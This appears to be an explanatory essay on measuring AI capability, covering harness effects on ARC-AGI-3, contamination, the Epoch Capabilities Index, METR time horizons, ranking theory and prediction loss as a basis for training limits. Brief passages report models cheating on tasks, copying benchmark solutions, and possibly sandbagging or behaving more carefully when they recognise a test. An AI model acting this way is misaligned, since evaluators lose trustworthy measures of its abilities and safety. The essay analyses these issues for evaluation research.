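ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with humans. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were for the same games, but with different harnesses (the software that connects the model to the test).

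The main difference was what information the model retained. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

The two headline scores also came from runs at different levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored 62.7% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high". ARC Prize's full results separate the effect of the harness from that of the effort setting.

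| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the run's cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it ever did in the Standard one.

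OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history.

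Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other companies' models, because it came from the Standard harness, which gives every model the same basic interface. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did this too. The gap between 62.7% and 7.8% is still very large.

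The higher figure is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's tools. Using the same harness for every model may also handicap some more than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than models trained differently. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, which will let readers compare models that each use their own developer's tools.

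### Why a score is a lower bound

A benchmark score is a lower bound on what a model can do, as long as the passes are genuine. A model that fails a task in one attempt, with one harness and budget, might pass in another. Better elicitation, which is the effort to get a model to show its abilities, can raise the score without further training. On the Erdős benchmark, for instance, a model gets no credit for a correct argument that it fails to write out in Lean.

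Extra attempts and tools can both raise a model's benchmark score. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 49%, including 14 problems that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent was the only model with web search, so its success on those 14 may be due more to its tools than to the model itself.

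In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much better models could do in combination. They ran 21 models, most of them from 2025, on 16 benchmarks of coding, reasoning, medicine and other subjects, ten times per question. They then calculated the score of an imaginary "oracle" that always sends a question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Suppose one model always gets only the first six questions right on a ten-question test, and another always gets only the last six right. Each model scores 60%, but the oracle scores 100%.

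Choosing the model with the best results on each question would overstate the gain, because some models do well by luck. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the luckiest would probably get it right in eight or more of ten tries. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what the oracle's score would be with many more runs, and by fitting a statistical model of question difficulty and of each model's ability in each topic.

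After this correction, the oracle made on average 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark. If it could also try several answers to each question and keep a correct one, it made 82% fewer errors. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, choosing the right model for each question raised the score from 94% to 99%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which involves long tasks on a computer, the score rose only from 40.8% to 49%.

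The 54% figure weights benchmarks equally, whether they have few errors left or many. The average score rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which cuts the average error rate by only 36%. The oracle also uses advance information about which model is likely to succeed, which no real user has. The 82% figure also assumes a judge that always recognises a correct answer and costs nothing. This is nearly true for some coding and mathematics problems but not for most medical questions.

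Even with these limits, the study is good evidence that a single run of a single model understates what people can do with the models they already have. It is less useful for ranking models, because much of the gain comes from combining several. A rule applied to one model at a time would not capture that part of the gain.

### Contamination and evaluation awareness

Contamination means that a model saw the test questions or answers in training. This can raise its score without improving its performance on new problems, so a contaminated score is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability.

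SWE-bench Verified provides unusually direct evidence that models have memorized benchmark material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or of the original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced one fix from the task's identification number alone.

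A model can also look up the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

One way to check for contamination is to keep some problems secret and see whether models do worse on them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, including 28 of the 48 private ones in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but there are too few problems to rule it out.

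Using unsolved problems avoids contamination only until their solutions are published. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in the Erdős benchmark, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. A future model may have been trained on those proofs. Epoch AI suggests comparing such models only on the conjectures that were still unsolved when their training data ended, which would leave at most 51 for a model whose training data ended after that date.

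Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a separate problem. The model may hold back on purpose, which lowers its score on tests of ability, or take more care than it does in ordinary use, which makes it look safer. Repeating the test won't reveal either behaviour if the model recognises the test every time.

### Does a test measure what it claims to?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test of medical questions may have a perfect answer key and still be a poor guide to how well a model would advise patients. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025. Zhu reports that only 53.4% of them came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, but its users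 have to guess what a higher score means.

Zhu examined four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, using July 2026 results from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Scores on these benchmarks correlated with scores on academic tests almost as closely as they did with one another, and the paid-work benchmarks did not form a distinct group in the statistical analysis. A good score on them may therefore reflect general ability more than any special aptitude for office work. The study did not check the scores against how models perform in real jobs.

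The lack of statistical tests matters most for close rivals. If we treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model solves half of 41 problems, the standard error of its score is 7.8 percentage points. Halving that error would take four times as many problems, which is expensive when specialists have to write each one.

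On Tier 4, Astra scored 97.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 40 and 36 problems out of 41. Suppose Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did and four more. If the two models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, and the same model would solve all four one time in eight. This ten-point gap is therefore only weak evidence that Astra is the better mathematician, although its results on the Erdős problems also suggest that it is.

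### What a well-run comparison establishes

A controlled benchmark is still much better evidence than a list of a model's achievements. In a lecture quoted by Epoch AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said of AI's mathematical results that "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers often don't disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much human mathematicians helped. A benchmark can fix the problems and the budget in advance, allow no human help and report every result.

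A benchmark comparison shows that one model did better than another on a kind of task, under the conditions tested, if the tasks are sound and new to the models, the harness is the same, and the gap is larger than chance would explain. Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is strong evidence that Astra is better at learning unfamiliar games when it can keep only its own notes. An outsider with access to both models and the test can repeat the comparison, which is rarely possible for training compute.

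Benchmark scores are enough for a rule about a specific ability, provided that someone keeps replacing the test as models improve. They come too late to prevent a training run from starting, although a developer can test intermediate versions during the run. Ranking models overall also requires someone to decide how much each test counts.

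## Can many scores be combined into one scale?

A combined index turns the results of many tests into one number per model. This makes a flaw in any one test matter less, and the index can still be used to compare models after its older tests saturate. Every index has to weight its tests, though in some the weights are hard to see.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links tests

Suppose a model from 2023 scored 50% on an easy test and a model from 2026 scored 50% on a hard one. Nobody can compare the two models from these scores alone, but if other models took both tests, their results can link the two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on such links. Ho and colleagues described its method, which resembles the item response theory that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different exams.

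Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a model whose ability is far above that difficulty should score close to 100%. The slope is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

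A small example shows how the linking works. Three models have taken two tests, and only the middle model has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | – | 50% |

Let both slopes be 1 and the difficulty of the easy test be 0. The log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), then equal C − D. The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0. The middle model scored 88%, which has log-odds of about 2, so its ability is about 2. It scored 12% on the hard test, which has log-odds of about −2, so that test has a difficulty of about 4. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also about 4. By the formula, the new model would score 98% on the easy test, and the old model would score 2% on the hard one.

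The new model's position depends on the middle model's results. If a better harness had raised the middle model's score on the hard test to 18%, the test's difficulty and the new model's ability would both be estimated at about 3.5, even though nobody had retested the new model.

Real data has many such links, and software estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. More links make the estimates steadier but don't remove the problem entirely. Costa cites simulations in which this kind of method gave unstable rankings when the models were few or closely related.

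The data cannot determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. If we doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every slope, the formula would predict the same scores. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

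### What a point means

The values below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

Epoch AI gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in an earlier edition. GPT-6 Astra, released two days after the date of this table, scores 166 or 167, depending on the edition.

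Percentage differences between scores on Epoch AI's scale aren't meaningful, because they depend on which two fixed points Epoch AI chose. With fixed points of 130 and 150, GPT-5's score of 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 125.8. With 30 and 50, GPT-5 would score 50, nearly twice GPT-4's 25.8.

If the formula is right, a gain of a given number of ECI points always changes the log-odds of success on any one test by the same amount. The effect on the score depends on the test. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano had 138.8 points and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, had 142.0 points and scored 19%. The same gain in points would add almost nothing to the score on a test that both models had saturated. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

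A point can also be read as time. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so a point represents about 26 days of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning, at which a point took two months. The recent trend has been fairly regular. A line through the record-setting models up to June 2026 predicted 165.3 points for early September, close to Astra's actual score.

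The index is much less reliable for models of the same generation. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sol lie within 1.5 points of each other, with intervals about six points wide. Overlapping intervals alone don't prove the order is uncertain, because two models' errors can partly cancel, but orders do change between editions. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the earlier edition and trailed it by a quarter of a point in the later one.

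Claims about the speed of progress depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make that acceleration larger, and compressing it would make the acceleration smaller or remove it, without changing any model's rank. The ECI's spacing follows from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose, partly for simplicity. Similarly, in a price index built from benchmark scores, which Zhu cites, dropping the tests suspected of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

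### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, expresses ability as a length of time. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run a model on the tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

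This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The main advantage is that the difficulty depends on how long people take, not on which other models have taken the test. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 65% chance on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a user can safely leave the model alone with two hours' worth of work. Task length t is also the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working.

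The method becomes unreliable when a model passes most of the longest tasks. The curve then crosses 50% at a length beyond any of METR's tasks, and small changes in the results move that point a long way. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts where the model cheated. METR said none of the three estimates was robust.

The formula shows how the range can become so wide. With β still at 0.6 and the longest tasks taking eight hours, a model that passes 55% of those tasks has a horizon of 10 hours. At 85% the horizon is 59 hours, and at 95% it is 240 hours. Counting cheating attempts as failures rather than successes lowers the pass rate, so a disagreement about a modest number of attempts can change the horizon by a factor of more than twenty.

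New versions of the task set also change the scale. Costa compared the logarithms of seven models' horizons on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, if one model's horizon was four times another's on the old version, it would be about 5.3 times on the new one. Progress therefore looks faster on the new version even for the same models. Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31.

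Ho and colleagues compared their scale with METR's time horizons. Across the models measured by both, ability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. This is some evidence that both methods measure something real and that combining tests helps, but it is weaker than it looks. Newer models do better on almost everything, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate even if they have little else in common.

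### How weights decide the order

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version and 53 on a later one, though the model had not become weaker. Comparing scores across versions can therefore give misleading results. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in 2025, slightly more than the 65.7 that Claude Fable 5.1 scored a year later on version 4.1.1. On the ECI, however, Fable 5.1 scores higher, at 164 compared with 145 for the DeepSeek model.

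Changing how much each test counts can reverse the order of two models, even when the tests and scores stay the same. Astra leads Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) and trails it on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%). The table shows these results averaged in two ways.

| Weight on mathematics | Weight on the exam | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77.4 | 76.4 |
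| 40% | 60% | 73.4 | 74.1 |

The order changes when the weight on mathematics falls below about 44%. Someone who wants a model for research mathematics would choose a weight above that, and someone who wants answers to questions from many fields would choose one below it, without either being wrong about the models.

The order also depends on the unit of measurement. In an average of percentages, a rise from 88% to 98% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 60%. In log-odds, the first rise is more than four times as large because it removes most of the remaining errors. If we convert the four scores to log-odds and keep the weights at 40% and 60%, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 1.66 to 1.16. Fable 5.1 would lead only if the weight on mathematics fell below about 16%.

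The ECI has no table of weights. Its fitting procedure sets them, and they differ from model to model. A test has the most influence on a model's estimated ability when the model scores near 50%, where the curve is steepest. At 97.6%, a small change in ability changes the predicted score by only about a tenth as much, so a test that a model has nearly saturated hardly affects its place on the index. This weighting is sensible, but the index also depends on which tests are included. An index built from many coding tests and few others would mostly measure coding, and Fable 5.1 would then lead Astra, as it does on Epoch AI's software engineering version.

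### What Arrow's theorem rules out

One way to try to avoid arguments about weights and units is to use only the order of the models on each test. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt treat this as an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about elections then applies to benchmarks.

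Simple majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three tests rank models A, B and C as follows.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If model A beats model B on two of three tests, B beats model C on two, and C beats A on two, then ranking each pair by who wins more tests produces a cycle, with no model in first place.

Arrow's theorem covers every rule that turns the tests' rankings into a combined ranking. If there are at least three models and a finite number of tests, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

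1. It gives a complete ranking without circles, whatever rankings the tests produce.
2. If every test puts A above B, the combined ranking puts A above B.
3. The combined order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B.
4. No single test determines the combined ranking regardless of the others.

Common ranking rules usually break the third condition. Suppose a leaderboard gives a model two points for coming first on a test, one for second and none for third. Three tests rank the models A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B leads with seven points, followed by A with six and C with two. If the operator removes C, A takes the lead because it beats B on three of the five tests. If a regulation applied only to the leading model, the presence of a weak third model would decide which company had to comply.

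Zhang and Hardt also measured how much this matters in practice on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the model rankings differed from task to task within a benchmark, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. A benchmark with more varied tasks covers more of what people might care about, but its overall ranking is less stable.

The theorem does not apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Astra's average does not depend on which other models took the tests, so the third condition holds. But someone has to decide how many points on one test equal a point on another, which is the choice of weights and units again. The ECI also uses the size of the scores, but it does not satisfy the third condition, because other models' results help determine how hard each test is.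 New results for those models can reverse the order of two models whose own scores have stayed the same.

None of this is a problem if all the tests rank the models in the same order, and it is a minor one if they mostly agree. Whether a single scale works therefore depends on how closely scores on different tests correlate.

### Is there one ability behind the scores?

Scores on different tests go together closely. Zhu reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. If every pair of twelve tests had exactly this correlation, a single combined score would account for

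(1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12 = 75%

of the variation in all twelve. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people, whose results on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and they call the shared part the general factor. To look for one, researchers use factor analysis, which tries to explain many correlated scores by a few hidden quantities called factors.

A general factor does not show that models have one underlying ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Models' scores on unrelated tasks could likewise correlate because larger and newer models do better on many of them. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with parameter count.

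Kearns tried to separate ability from size using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. He compared their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between parts was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of parameter count. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between parts, but much of it remains unexplained.

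In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the 19 parts shared. Kearns then included parameter count in the statistical model and transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score. The dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on logic, sarcasm and common sense, and the third on keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size.

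His own results suggest instead that the change of scale was enough to break up the general factor. When he transformed the scores but left out parameter count, he got almost the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. His model also predicted results on held-out parts somewhat better than a rival method, with a lower error on 12 of 19, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

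Zhu's study of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard covers stronger and more recent models. The main analysis used 96 configurations (each a model at a given reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, including the four that imitate paid work. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Since most companies do not publish parameter counts, Zhu adjusted for release date, and the share fell to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points has an interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so release date may explain a large part of the general factor or none of it. Converting scores to log-odds raised the factor's share to 91.8%, although a similar transformation had broken up the general factor in Kearns's data.

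Zhu used two tests, with criteria fixed in advance, to find out whether the twelve benchmarks measure more than one thing. The structural test compares the factors with those that random numbers would produce. In the date-adjusted data, a second factor needed a strength of at least 1.57 to count, but it reached only 0.91. By this test there is only one factor, with no separate one for the paid-work benchmarks.

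The predictive test had the opposite result. Zhu hid one paid-work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first from their plain average and then from three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors 81%. The gain is small, but its interval excludes zero. Three factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better than the average did. The advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, though those methods were less accurate overall.

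The two results are compatible because a second factor can be too weak to distinguish from chance among 96 configurations and still improve a prediction slightly. The sample includes the same model at several reasoning settings, but Zhu repeated the predictive test with one entry per model and got nearly the same gain.

Both studies cover models of very different strength, and this makes a single scale look better than it is for comparing rivals. Suppose a score is the sum of a general ability and a strength specific to the test. Across all models, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the specific strengths have one of 4. Two tests then have a correlation of

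10² / (10² + 4²) = 0.86

Among the few leading models, general ability might vary by only 2 points, while the specific strengths still vary by 4. The correlation is then

2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.20

A single number would rank models from different years well but would be of little help in telling which of this month's models is better at a given task. Astra and Fable 5.1, for example, are two points apart on the ECI, yet Astra leads by nearly ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and Fable 5.1 leads by nearly eight on Humanity's Last Exam. The ECI's predictions for individual benchmarks can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues found that it underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, and that on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

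### One number or a profile

The alternative to a single scale is a profile, which reports several measures separately. Costa argues for this in an audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. He lists 16 kinds of measure, including training resources, performance at different inference budgets, reliability over repeated attempts, safety, people's preferences and results in real workplaces, and finds none that could replace the others. The list comes from a review of 56 sources, but he scored the maturity of each kind of measure himself, and the audit is a single-author preprint.

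The best reason to report a profile of separate scores is that an average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. An average is reasonable for a buyer who wants a good all-round assistant, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model that can break into computer systems is still dangerous if it is bad at chemistry, yet the weakness in chemistry would lower its combined score, and a rule based on that score might miss it.

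A profile does not rank models by itself, however, and a rule has to say which models it covers. A legislator could set a limit on each measure and cover any model that exceeds at least one. This needs no weights, but it makes false alarms more likely. If each of 16 measures had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

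1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

Real tests are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but adding measures would still raise it. Covering only models that exceed every limit has the opposite fault, because one low score would exempt a model, and a developer could produce one on purpose.

There are also too few public results for a complete profile. Of the 62 models in Costa's audit, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. None of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a time horizon. METR had produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results that he examined, so most of the evidence comes from one set of tasks and one way of scoring. The ECI can place a model on its scale using results from only some of the tests, which is an advantage when so many results are missing.

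A combined index works better than separate scores for following progress over several years and for distinguishing models a generation apart. In these comparisons, the weight given to each test matters little, and one flawed test has a limited effect. For comparing close competitors or assessing a particular danger, the separate scores give information that the index omits. An evaluator can publish both. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a United States government body, did something close to this in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Costa, it estimated ability with an item-response model and also reported costs, using the same software and token budgets throughout.

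Costa's most practical proposal, which would help either approach, is for evaluators to keep a fixed panel of models with downloadable weights and rerun them all whenever a test changes. Because the panel's abilities stay the same, any shift in its scores would come from the test, and evaluators could correct for it before comparing new models with old ones.

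## Could prediction loss serve as the common measure?

Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token. Calculating it requires only a choice of text, while a combined index requires someone to choose the tests and how to weight them. In the essay "Perplexity and Intelligence", published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed prediction loss as a common measure for frontier developers and gave OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5.

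### The argument for loss

In Pachocki's simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to elicit abilities already latent in the model. New and hard-to-predict abilities come mainly from pretraining. He admits that better algorithms can blur the distinction between the stages but thinks it still holds.

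Loss also stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. Most modern tests would be pointless for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the tests from their day were largely saturated by the time GPT-4 came out. But a developer can measure the loss of all these models on the same text.

Another reason is that AI systems are starting to do AI research, and loss measures what the research achieves whether people or machines did it. In mathematics, for example, Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and that after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because researchers often overlook simple ideas for years. He expects AI to speed up work on monitoring too, but probably not by enough.

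He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits and milestones would follow.

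The proposal to tie AI limits to perplexity is not yet a rule that anyone could apply. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that it sets no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that it doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

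### The published series

The table gives the main points of OpenAI's series. The perplexities assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
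| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

He also says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses fell below 0.8.

These differences look small because loss is averaged per token. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, a loss of 0.91 adds up to 910 and a loss of 0.76 to 760. The better predictor could therefore compress the file into about 16% less space.

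The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose these figures because OpenAI relies on them most. He concedes that code is a poor measure of general ability for models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in about six. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

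The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration itself, because progress in the earlier period was uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the first fitted line implies for the whole period up to 2026. It then hardly changed until GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this explanation but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

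Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks a complete system for slowing development would have to address the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

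### What loss adds to training compute

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would account for better training methods. If a new method reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit would still apply at the same quality of prediction. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

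A developer can also check loss throughout pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit. Kaplan says developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A rule would have to specify when to measure it, because loss usually drops further when developers reduce the learning rate near the end of a run. Otherwise a developer could stop with a model whose loss is just above the limit but would fall below it with a little more training.

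Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits in many possible schemes. But Pachocki concedes that developers' figures are hard to compare, that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any useful task, that it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

### Why loss per token misleads

Developers can't fairly compare loss per token between models that use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.2. Another splits it into "un", with a probability of 0.4, and "happy", with a probability of 0.5 after "un". Both models give the whole word a probability of 0.2, so they predict it equally well. But the first has a loss of 1.61 per token and the second only 0.80, because the second model's total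 loss is the same but covers two tokens.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 bytes of text (a byte is the unit computers use to store characters).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Model B has the lower loss per token, but it predicts the text worse. Dividing the total by the number of bytes corrects the order:

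loss per byte = (number of tokens × loss per token) / number of bytes

This works because a model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the total loss is the negative logarithm of the whole text's probability. The number of bytes is the same for both models.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* makes an equivalent correction by dividing every model's total loss by the same model's token count. Model B's total loss of 208, divided by Model A's 250 tokens, gives 0.832, compared with 0.80 for Model A. The correction needs only the ordinary perplexity score and the two token counts. It is slightly inaccurate because a model could usually produce the same text through several token sequences, and the score includes only one. Including all of them would be more exact but would take much more computation.

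Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, argues that this problem would affect OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. Its models use many more tokens per word, he writes, so their loss per token is lower and they would seem closer to any limit than they are. With the tokenizers in the example, a limit of 0.70 per token would stop Model B's developer at a loss of 0.224 per byte. At that loss per byte, Model A would have a loss of 0.90 per token, close to GPT-4's figure on OpenAI's test.

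Several OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy. But part of Manheim's complaint is that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

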